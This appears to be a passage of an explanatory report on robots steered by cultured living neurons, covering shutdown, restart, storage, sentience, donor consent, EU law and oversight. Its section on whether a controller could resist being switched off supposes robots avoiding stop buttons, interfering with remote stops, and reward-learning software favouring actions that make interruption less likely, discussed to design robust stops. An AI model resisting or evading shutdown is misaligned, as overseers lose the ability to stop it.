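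Cooling has a similar drawback, because turning off the incubator to calm the robot could make it twitch first. When de la Peña and colleagues cooled their cultures from normal body temperature, large bursts of synaptic activity began at about 34 °C. Cooling from 39 to 35 °C had no such effect, which suggests that the trigger was a particular temperature rather than the change. The activity tended to fade if the cold continued. In *Spontaneous Activity Characteristics of 3D “Optonets”*, three-dimensional cultures also fired more, and less regularly, at 34 °C than at 37 °C. Deeper cooling suppresses brain activity, but *Effects of Cortical Cooling on Activity Across Layers* notes that some cortical activity may persist even below 32 °C.

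Light should be the fastest way to silence neurons with added light-sensitive proteins, such as those of Newman's group, because no drug has to spread through the medium. However, the neurons stay silent only while the light is on. Engineers want a safety device to keep a machine off if the power fails, but here a power cut would let the neurons fire again, possibly with a burst of the kind the group saw in one culture.

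None of these methods is a good emergency stop. Most are too slow, and the fast one acts on the neurons, so the robot still needs brakes. They are more useful for research, or for calming seizure-like activity after the robot has stopped.

### Ending the tissue's life

A laboratory can kill the tissue by withdrawing its food, oxygen or warmth, or more quickly by adding disinfectant. Whether it should is a moral question, but the practical difficulty is knowing when the tissue is dead.

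A culture that has stopped firing may still be alive. Voogd and colleagues kept human neuron cultures at 2% oxygen, and about half of the firing came back when they restored the oxygen, even though the cultures had been silent for at least six hours. If someone turned off the gas supply to a discarded culture and it was turned back on two days later, the tissue might start firing again. This is harmless if the tissue has no connection to a robot, so anyone retiring a living controller should permanently disconnect it first rather than rely on a quiet recording.

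### Restarting after a break

A software controller can resume unchanged from a saved copy. It still needs to check its sensors and work out where it is, because the robot's surroundings may have changed.

Tissue keeps changing while it is disconnected. The pole-balancing organoids lost their training during a 45-minute rest. In *The Association between Hypoxia-Induced Low Activity and Apoptosis*, the firing rate of even the control cultures, which received neither TTX nor low oxygen, fell to about 30% of normal over 24 hours, possibly because they were running out of glucose. Changing the medium restored the firing rate. A robot restarted before that change might have missed obstacles because its tissue was short of nutrients.

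Silencing the tissue during the break may make the change larger. Wrosch and colleagues estimated the connections in their cultures from the order in which neurons became active. Cultures silenced for two days had nearly twice as many connections as untreated ones, and a spike in one neuron had a 37% to 46% chance of passing to a connected neuron, compared with about 20% without silencing. Together, these changes made the silenced networks almost four times as efficient at transmitting signals.

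These differences could have a large effect on a robot. Suppose a signal has to cross three connections in a row to trigger a turn. At 20% per connection, it gets through 0.8% of the time. At 37% to 46%, it gets through about 5% to 10% of the time, so the same stimulus would turn the robot about 6 to 12 times as often. Real networks have many parallel routes, and nobody has measured this effect on a robot, but a decoder calibrated before a weekend of silence could be badly wrong afterward.

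A culture of living neurons cannot be restored from a backup because, as Jordan and colleagues point out, nobody can set the parameters of living tissue individually. Even if a perfect scan recorded the strength of every synapse, no one could write those strengths into another dish, or back into the original after it had changed. Storing them would be easy, since at four bytes per synapse, a culture of 200,000 neurons with 1,000 synapses each would need only 0.8 gigabytes.

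A cautious restart would therefore include tests that a software controller can often skip:

1. With the motor power off, the operator compares the temperature, flow of medium and spontaneous firing with records from before the stop.
2. The software sends test pulses across the full range of strengths that the encoder uses, and compares the responses with earlier ones.
3. If they differ by more than a limit set in advance, the operator refits the decoder or retrains the tissue.
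4. The robot runs with its wheels off the ground while the encoder receives recorded sensor readings.
5. A person deliberately restores the motor power, at low speed and with the electronic override active.

Robbins and colleagues took a similar precaution. If an organoid never balanced the virtual pole for more than 10 seconds in the first cycle, they chose different neurons.

The tests take about ten minutes at one response every ten seconds because, as with new cultures, it takes 59 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. The European Union's regulation allows a machine in automatic mode to restart without a person's intervention, provided this creates no hazard. That would be hard to show for a living controller that nobody had tested since it stopped.

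### Storing tissue cold or frozen

The tissue keeps ageing while it is stored in an incubator. If a culture lives for six months, a two-month break uses up a third of its life. Its pumps and heater also need power throughout. Kagan and colleagues note that cultures taken directly from animals typically last only weeks, so a robot that used one might have no controller left after a few months in storage.

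Cold could in principle slow this down. In *Dendritic Spines and Pre-Synaptic Boutons Are Stable Despite Local Deep Hypothermic Challenge*, researchers cooled an area of living cortex to about 22 °C for four hours and then rewarmed it. The small structures on either side of the synapses remained stable. This is encouraging, but the tissue was inside an animal, with a blood supply, and four hours is a short storage time. A synapse's strength can also change without altering its appearance, and such a change would be enough to spoil a trained response.

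Mild cooling can also help during an oxygen shortage. Voogd and colleagues kept some cultures at 34 °C during 48 hours of low oxygen, and these were more active afterwards than the ones kept at 37 °C. But the cooled cultures' network bursts became 1.7 times as frequent as before the shortage. In a robot, this would be a new fault, because the decoder would have been calibrated for fewer bursts.

FinalSpark already grows its organoids from frozen neural progenitors, cells that can still develop into neurons. The organoids are mature enough for the electrodes at 12 weeks of age. A laboratory can therefore store frozen cells for a replacement controller, but the replacement takes months to grow and has none of the old controller's training.

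Freezing a trained controller would be much harder. The cells would have to survive ice formation or the chemicals that prevent it, and the synapses would have to keep their relative strengths. Even if an organoid fired normally after thawing, it might no longer do the task. Apparently no one has published an experiment in which a trained living controller kept its skill after being frozen. For now, the practical spare is another living organoid. FinalSpark can keep one alive for years in a gently shaken dish, but someone would have to train it from the beginning.

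### Could a living controller resist being switched off?

To resist shutdown, a controller needs a way to affect the switch or the person using it, a signal that shutdown is coming, and a process that strengthens responses that prevent shutdown. Present cultures have no direct access to the switch, because a decoder turns their spikes into only a few movement commands. No experiment has shown that a culture's activity represents the switch or the prospect of shutdown.

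A robot could still avoid its stop button by accident. Suppose the only button is on the robot's back and the tissue has been trained to steer the robot away from nearby objects. The robot may then turn away from a hand reaching for the button. A simple obstacle-avoiding program would do the same, and neither controller needs to represent the button. A stop button that the operator carries solves the problem for both.

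A more realistic concern is that stopping the robot could accidentally train the tissue. The pole-balancing organoids learned from pulses that arrived after a failure, and Shahaf and Marom's cultures learned when the pulses stopped. Starting or stopping the pulses may therefore affect what the tissue does later.

A stop button might work by sending rapid pulses into the tissue, which is supposed to respond by making the robot stand still. If the robot drove out of radio range, the pulses would end. If this happened often enough, it could strengthen the response that took the robot out of range. The robot would then become harder to stop, even without understanding what the button was for.

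Turning off all stimulation could cause the opposite problem. If an operator presses stop when a robot heads for a staircase, the stimulation ends just after the mistake. If the tissue learned as Shahaf and Marom's cultures did, this would make the robot more likely to head for the stairs again. Nobody has shown either effect on a robot, and both depend on the tissue remembering the event long enough to affect the robot's later behavior.

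The off switch should therefore stop the motors directly, send no stop signal to the tissue, and change the tissue's stimulation as little as possible. In one untested approach, the encoder could disconnect from the sensors and switch to random background pulses at the same average rate, then fade them out after a random delay. The pattern of pulses would still change, so this would not hide the stop completely, but it would avoid a sudden start or end that could act as a training signal.

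Software that learns from rewards can have a related problem. If an interruption reduces its reward, training may favour actions that make interruptions less likely. Engineers can leave interrupted runs out of the software's training data. Those working with living neurons can withhold deliberate feedback, but they can't remove an interruption from the experience that shapes the neurons' connections.

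Experimenters could test whether stopping has this effect by stopping one group of neuron-driven robots whenever they turn left, and a second group just as often but at random moments. If left turns became rarer or more common only in the first group, the stops would be training the tissue. Repeating the test with the background pulses would show whether they reduce the effect.

Larger systems with longer memories would be more concerning. Tissue that kept its training for weeks could link a stop to events that regularly came before it, such as an operator's approach. A robot with an arm could push the operator's hand away or block the button, and one with network access might be able to interfere with a remote stop. In a hybrid like the Doom system, the learned encoder or decoder might learn to resist a stop before the neurons did, because reinforcement learning already trains that software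 to increase its reward.

A hard-wired stop would still work on these systems, however capable the controller is, as long as the robot cannot bypass the circuit, reach the switch or prevent a person from using it. As robots gain arms, network access and longer training, engineers will have to test whether those conditions hold, as well as testing the switch.

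## What do law and ethics ask of those who run or stop it?

Stopping a robot's motors does not harm its neurons, but killing the neurons might be wrong if they can feel. Most scientists think present cultures and organoids cannot feel. The law on the machine itself is less settled, because legislators wrote the rules for robots and AI with electronics in mind. No country appears to have a law specifically for robots controlled by living neurons.

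### Can the tissue feel anything?

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, defines sentience in its report *Neural organoids* (2026) as the capacity to experience feelings such as pain, pleasure, sadness or joy. The report describes a broad scientific consensus that current organoids are too simple to be sentient.

The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) takes a similar position. The Transmitter's *What is the future of organoid and assembloid regulation?* reports that, according to the society's guidelines, no evidence suggests that any brain organoid senses pain or is conscious. The guidelines also advise researchers to watch for ethical issues as organoids become more complex. The 2025 update to ISSCR's *Guidelines for Stem Cell Research and Clinical Translation* changed only the sections on embryo models, so the position on organoids dates from 2021,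 before Cortical Labs published its Pong experiment and before organoids balanced a virtual pole. Neither experiment tested for feelings, so the position may well still be right.

In The Scientist's *Human Neural Organoid Research Needs Better Regulation*, the Stanford legal scholar Hank Greely explains that scientists consider pain unlikely because organoids are not big or complex enough. The largest have one or two million neurons, compared with nearly 90 billion in a human brain. But a honeybee has only about a million neurons, and a fruit fly has about 140,000, fewer than the 200,000 in the culture that played Doom. Scientists still disagree about whether insects feel pain, so a low neuron count doesn't rule it out. Lack of organisation is a better reason to doubt that cultured neurons feel pain, because an insect's neurons form specialised circuits that evolved to run a body, whereas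 those in a flat culture connect largely at random.

That reason will become weaker as laboratories build more organised tissue. They already fuse organoids that resemble different parts of the nervous system into larger structures called assembloids. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics describes one that researchers built from sensory, spinal, thalamic and cortical tissue to study how signals about pain and touch reach the brain. Passing on a signal about an injury is not the same as feeling pain, but a robot that used such tissue would deserve a closer look than one that used a flat layer of cortical cells.

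Connecting tissue to a robot may itself raise the question of whether the tissue can feel. The council wants researchers to have a framework for identifying "sentience candidates", the philosopher Jonathan Birch's term for systems with a realistic enough chance of feeling that it would be irresponsible to ignore it. Among the factors that might make tissue a candidate, the council lists a link to a computer system that lets the tissue interact with the outside world, which every living controller has. The council would treat such indicators as a reason for more ethical review, not as proof of sentience or a reason to stop the research.

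A robot's behaviour would be poor evidence of whether its neurons feel pain. Experts who assessed crabs and octopuses for the British government used eight criteria, some about the animals' nervous systems and some about their behaviour, and the assessment helped to win those animals legal protection. In a robot with a living controller, however, the decoder determines what the spikes do. The robot may back away from a hot surface because an engineer assigned "reverse" to the neurons that the heat sensor activates. If the engineer swapped two entries in the decoder, the same spikes would drive the robot towards the heat. Equally, tissue that did feel pain could show it only through the few commands that the engineer had provided.

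### The word "sentience" in the DishBrain paper

The title of Kagan and colleagues' 2022 DishBrain paper says that neurons in a dish "exhibit sentience". The paper uses a technical definition of sentience, roughly the ability to respond to sensory input through adaptive internal processes. This definition does not require feeling, and the gel that improved at Pong arguably meets it too.

*A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023) describes a widespread negative reaction among scientists. The Nuffield report cites this letter for the argument that terms such as "intelligence" and "sentience" lack scientific support and could mislead the public. When the paper making the claims came out, the Science Media Centre (2022) published an expert comment that the results were interesting and important, but simple circuit responses.

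Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, replied that they had meant the word to be "deflationary", with a modest meaning that experiments could test. Theorists of the free energy principle similarly use "surprise" for a mathematical quantity. They pointed out that the published paper defined the word, and that a sentiment analysis had found less than 9% of the response to be negative. They also suggested that future papers include glossaries.

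The 9% figure is not an answer to the critics, because it seems to describe the response in general, while Balci and colleagues were writing about scientists. A definition inside a paper also does little to inform the many people who see only the title. But the dispute was about words, and neither side offered evidence that the neurons had felt anything. Someone deciding whether it is acceptable to kill a culture needs to use the everyday meaning of sentience, because tissue that responds without feeling has no welfare to protect.

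### Is precaution premature?

The Nuffield report cites the philosophers Jonathan Birch and Heather Browning, who argue that uncertainty about whether an animal is sentient should not delay proportionate protection against severe harm. One suggestion is to extend animal research laws to organoids. The case for acting early is in some ways stronger for neural tissue than for animals, because there is no agreed test for whether lab-grown tissue is sentient and scientists are deliberately making it more like a brain. A laboratory could therefore unknowingly create something that suffers.

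The number of cultures matters as well. Suppose a certain type of culture has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being able to feel, and a company runs 10,000 of them. Because they are all the same type, either none or nearly all of them can probably feel, even though the average works out to one. A small chance of harming thousands of sentient things could justify precautions that take little effort, such as avoiding unnecessary stimulation.

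The trouble with this argument is that nobody knows whether the chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 billion. With large enough numbers, the argument would also protect gels and software controllers. Precaution therefore needs a minimum standard of evidence, and the council finds no evidence that current organoids need legal protection. It considers legislation premature and disproportionate for now, and warns that early rules may restrict research more than the risks justify or soon become obsolete. Stanford University's *Building Guardrails Together* (2026), a summary of a November 2025 conference at Asilomar, California, reports that patient advocates there did not want research to slow down. Ethicists there recognised that rigid bans based on speculation could stifle valuable work.

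The practical disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because the council also wants precautions: guidance, records of all organoid projects and regular reviews of whether to legislate. The remaining dispute is over how much evidence should trigger a law.

Medical benefit is a weaker argument for robots than for most organoid research. *The technology, opportunities, and challenges of Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Kagan, Gyngell and colleagues, 2023) cites a "subsidiarity principle", under which researchers should run tests on whatever has the lowest moral status. The paper uses this principle to argue for testing on cultured neurons instead of animals where possible. For a delivery robot, the same principle would favour software over neurons if software can do the job. It would not rule out a robot built to study how neurons learn, because software can't replace the neurons in that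 experiment.

### What this means for shutdown

If the tissue cannot feel, a laboratory that ends its life owes nothing to the cells themselves. It still has to dispose of human cells as biological waste and keep any promises it made to the donor. On this view, FinalSpark did not have to justify replacing any of its many organoids for the organoids' sake.

If the tissue might feel, its owner needs a reason for killing it. Philosophers disagree about whether a painless death harms a being with no plans and no awareness of a future. Some think it does, because the being loses any good experiences it would have had. They agree far more widely that suffering is bad, so the method of killing matters either way. Slowly withdrawing oxygen looks like a poor choice, because the neurons may keep firing for more than a day. A cautious laboratory could instead stop the firing with tetrodotoxin and add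 disinfectant once the recording showed no activity. This assumes that any feeling would depend on firing, which is plausible but unproven. Veterinary bodies publish standards for killing laboratory animals humanely, but there appears to be no equivalent for neural tissue.

Owners would also need a reason to keep the tissue alive. If an owner retires a robot after one month, a culture that can live for six could spend another five in an incubator, perhaps with repeated seizure-like firing. Nobody knows which states would feel bad to a culture, if any would. DishBrain's neurons received unpredictable pulses after a miss, but a stimulus can change a network's connections without being unpleasant. A careful owner could decide in advance when to end each culture's life, treat seizure-like activity promptly, and avoid keeping cultures that nobody plans to use.

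Concern for the tissue is no reason to hesitate before stopping the motors, because a well-designed emergency stop leaves the life support running. If a robot is about to hit someone, the operator can press the button immediately and leave the decision about the tissue to people who have hours to consider it. Protecting people conflicts with keeping the tissue alive only if the motors and life support share a switch, or in an emergency such as a fire. Even then, possible harm to a few thousand or million cells would hardly outweigh a likely injury to a person. A sensible policy would let anyone nearby stop the robot, but allow only named staff to end the tissue's life.

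### What donors agreed to

A controller made of human neurons usually begins with donated skin or blood. Biobanks tend to ask donors for generic consent, which covers a wide range of unspecified research. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, donors may learn, for example, that their tissue might become a cell line. Such wording could cover use in a robot, which the donor never imagined. The council notes that biocomputing, the use of living neurons to process information, would have been hard to foresee even a few years ago.

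Some donors would probably object to their cells being used to control a robot. In a US study the council cites, some participants thought donors kept a metaphysical connection to organoids grown from their cells. Someone who gave skin cells for research on Parkinson's disease might not want neurons with their DNA to steer a security robot.

Biobanks could offer *tiered* consent, in which donors choose from a list of permitted uses, or *dynamic* consent, in which the biobank contacts them again about new uses. Both cost more to run, and the evidence on what donors want is mixed. In a British public dialogue, some participants thought such limits could discourage them from taking part, while most participants in an exercise across several European countries wanted some restrictions on broad consent. China's 2025 guidelines on organoid research favour dynamic consent when a project takes an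 unexpected new direction, which would seem to include a move from modelling a disease to driving a robot.

Kagan, Gyngell and colleagues consider informed consent "particularly challenging" for these systems because of what they may be able to do. They also argue that consent should not hold back research, because a few donors can supply enough cells for a large number of systems. But each donor's decision then matters more, since one person's cells could end up in thousands of robots. The same article lists robotics among the possible applications, so biobanks can no longer reasonably call robots unforeseeable. The council recommends that consent forms mention organoid uses that people can realistically envisage, and biobanks could easily add a line about robots.

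Limits on consent are useful only if someone checks that users follow them. The council reports that FinalSpark's remote users do not have to say what they intend to do with the organoids. If a donor agreed to medical research but not robotics, the company might not know that a user was breaking that condition. The council also wants British tissue banks to refuse foreign requests for uses that would be illegal or unethical in the UK. That recommendation covers access to tissue from a bank, but not a user abroad who steers a robot over the internet with neurons that stay in a British laboratory.

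### Does machinery law cover a living controller?

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. Its main definition of machinery is an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a drive system other than direct human or animal effort. The definition does not depend on the type of controller, so a robot dog with electric motors is machinery whether software or neurons steer it.

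Most of today's neuron-driven robots are probably exempt, because the regulation excludes machinery specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories. At trade fairs and demonstrations, companies may also display a robot that doesn't comply, as long as a visible sign says so and the people present are adequately protected. A company that sold a neuron-driven robot would need to comply. So would a company that built one to work in its own warehouse, because the regulation treats businesses that make machines for their own use as manufacturers.

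Some of the regulation's rules concern machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Its list of definitions does not include this phrase, but in ordinary language the phrase fits a culture of neurons whose connections keep changing. Whether a rule applies depends on the rest of its wording.

The strictest approval procedure, which requires an assessment by an outside body, covers self-evolving systems "using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". Changes in living synapses are not obviously machine learning, although a learned decoder like the one in the Doom system is. If a separate electronic override prevents collisions, the neurons also perform no safety function, so a living controller would probably avoid this procedure. If the designer relied on the tissue to brake for people, the only remaining argument for avoiding it would be that synaptic changes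 are not machine learning.

The design requirements for control systems are broader because they cover self-evolving behaviour without mentioning machine learning. The controller must not take the machine outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The manufacturer must also prevent changes to the machine's settings or rules that could create a hazard, including during learning. Because synapses keep changing, a manufacturer could comply only by putting the limits outside the tissue.

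Where relevant, the regulation requires a self-evolving machine to tell its operators in an understandable way what it is going to do and why. This would be especially hard for a robot driven by living neurons. It could announce that it is about to turn left, because the decoder has already chosen that command, but it could not explain why the neurons fired as they did. If current technology cannot fully meet an objective, the design must come as close as possible.

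Approval could also be a weaker guarantee for a living controller than for a software one. In an EU type-examination, one of the available procedures, an outside body examines a specimen and the manufacturer then makes sure that later machines match it. Mestre, Astobiza and colleagues (2024), in *Ethics and responsibility in biohybrid robotics research*, point out that identical manufacturing does not guarantee that two part-living robots will be even nominally identical. A later robot with the same motors and override as the specimen would still have a different culture of neurons.

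The European Commission could clarify some of this without a new law. It can add a type of machine to the strict list if the machine presents a serious potential risk and current methods of risk assessment are uncertain. As of May 2026, the list did not mention living tissue.

### AI law, robot standards and liability

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as decisions, that can affect physical or virtual environments. The European Commission's guidelines from February 2025 treat biological or organic systems as machine-based if they provide computational capacity. The guidelines are not binding, and no court appears to have ruled on a controller made of living neurons.

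The requirement to infer may be more of an obstacle, because the Act is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. The graphene robot follows such a rule, and its organoids do little more than relay a signal. A culture that learned its task would be more likely to count as an AI system. A robot built like the Doom system would probably qualify whatever its neurons did, because its encoder and decoder are learned. For other designs, whether the Act applies may depend on how much the neurons determine the robot's behavior, which few experiments have established.

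The Act exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research, so it too would mainly affect commercial robots. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, which in the 2024 version included AI used as a safety component in machines that need an outside assessment. People overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. For a neuron-driven robot, this presumably means halting the robot and not the neurons, since the purpose is to protect people.

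These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in effect since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Machinery Regulation applies from an earlier date.

Technical standards give more detailed instructions. In 2025, ISO published the first major revision since 2011 of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. The new version has more explicit requirements for safety functions and adds cybersecurity, but it has no special rules for living tissue. The standard covers programmable arms, so it could apply to a factory arm controlled by neurons but not to a small wheeled robot like Warwick's. Engineers could still use its methods to test the override on other robots, because those tests don't depend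 on what the controller is made of.

If a robot injures someone, the EU's new Product Liability Directive may determine who pays. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. That wording was probably meant for software, but it also fits a living controller well.

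Evidence would be hard to gather after an accident, because nobody can replay the tissue's activity. Under the directive, the court presumes a defect if technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the injured person shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption. Detailed logs of spikes, commands and life support would therefore help both sides.

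Where the neurons are kept might also affect the manufacturer's liability. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. If the robot carried its neurons on board, the manufacturer could argue that they had changed since then. It cannot use this defence if the defect lies in a digital service that it controls and the robot needs. If the neurons stayed in the manufacturer's server racks and steered the robot over the internet, a court might treat them as part of such a service. No court appears to have considered either situation.

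### Proposals for oversight

Research committees do not fully cover neural tissue. Greely told The Scientist that separate boards review research on people and on animals, but that organoids are neither. Britain's Human Tissue Act does not cover material created from human cells outside the body. The UK's Health Research Authority (HRA, 2026) says that organoid research comes within its remit if it involves people or their tissue. A British company that bought an existing cell line and used it to steer a robot might therefore need no approval for its work with the neurons. In the United States, organoids made from reprogrammed adult cells are largely unregulated at the federal level, according to the Nuffield report.

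China's April 2025 guidelines appear to be the first anywhere to focus on the ethics of organoid research. They call for specialised ethics committees and for several methods of monitoring for signs of consciousness, including recordings of electrical activity. A living controller already sits on electrodes, so these recordings would be easy to collect. Deciding which patterns should cause concern would be harder, and the guidelines do not yet include numerical thresholds.

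The Asilomar conference brought together seventy scientists, ethicists, patient advocates, journalists and policymakers. They made no binding decisions, but broadly agreed that the field needs continuous international monitoring and practical guidance. Stanford University describes a plan to produce draft guidelines and a monitoring system over two to three years, if it is funded. After the conference, Kate MacDuffie of the University of Washington told The Transmitter that American institutions should build on the stem cell committees many already have. That would be the quickest way to oversee a university laboratory's neuron-driven robot, but it would not necessarily help with a private company's.

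In Britain, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics wants its proposed guidance to suit both companies and universities, and to have both keep a record of every organoid project. Discussions about the guidance were at an early stage in July 2026, according to *BNA helps shape national best practice for neural organoid research* (British Neuroscience Association, 2026). In the Asia-Pacific region, *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research* (Ishida, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) presents recommendations from a working group on neuroethics. Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs co-wrote the paper, so at least one company that sells living neurons for computing has taken part in the debate.

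Mestre and colleagues are among the few to make proposals specifically for part-living robots. They found 1,648 publications on such machines, of which only 11 mentioned ethics in the title, abstract or keywords, and only five of those were relevant. Their search terms mostly described muscle-powered and other biohybrid devices, so the count may miss some work on neurons. In one of their scenarios, household robots contain so much living tissue that people begin to wonder whether the robots feel pain. A consequentialist would ask whether the robot's own pleasure or suffering changes the balance of benefit and harm, while a virtue ethicist would ask how treating a possibly sentient helper carelessly affects people's character.

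From scenarios like this, Mestre and colleagues derive six needs for a governance framework:

- risk assessments that weigh benefits and dangers in each area of use
- attention to fairness, equality and the environment
- a commitment to the common good and to accepted ethical standards
- discussion across disciplines about the moral status of the robots
- new ways for affected people to take part in decisions
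- better public understanding of the technology

These would help a government or funder decide which robots to support, but they give an operator little guidance. For instance, they don't establish who may end a culture's life, or whether a company that hosts the tissue must keep it alive after a customer's robot has stopped. Biohybrid Futures, a British project, is reviewing existing regulation and public attitudes to develop a more detailed framework for part-living robots.
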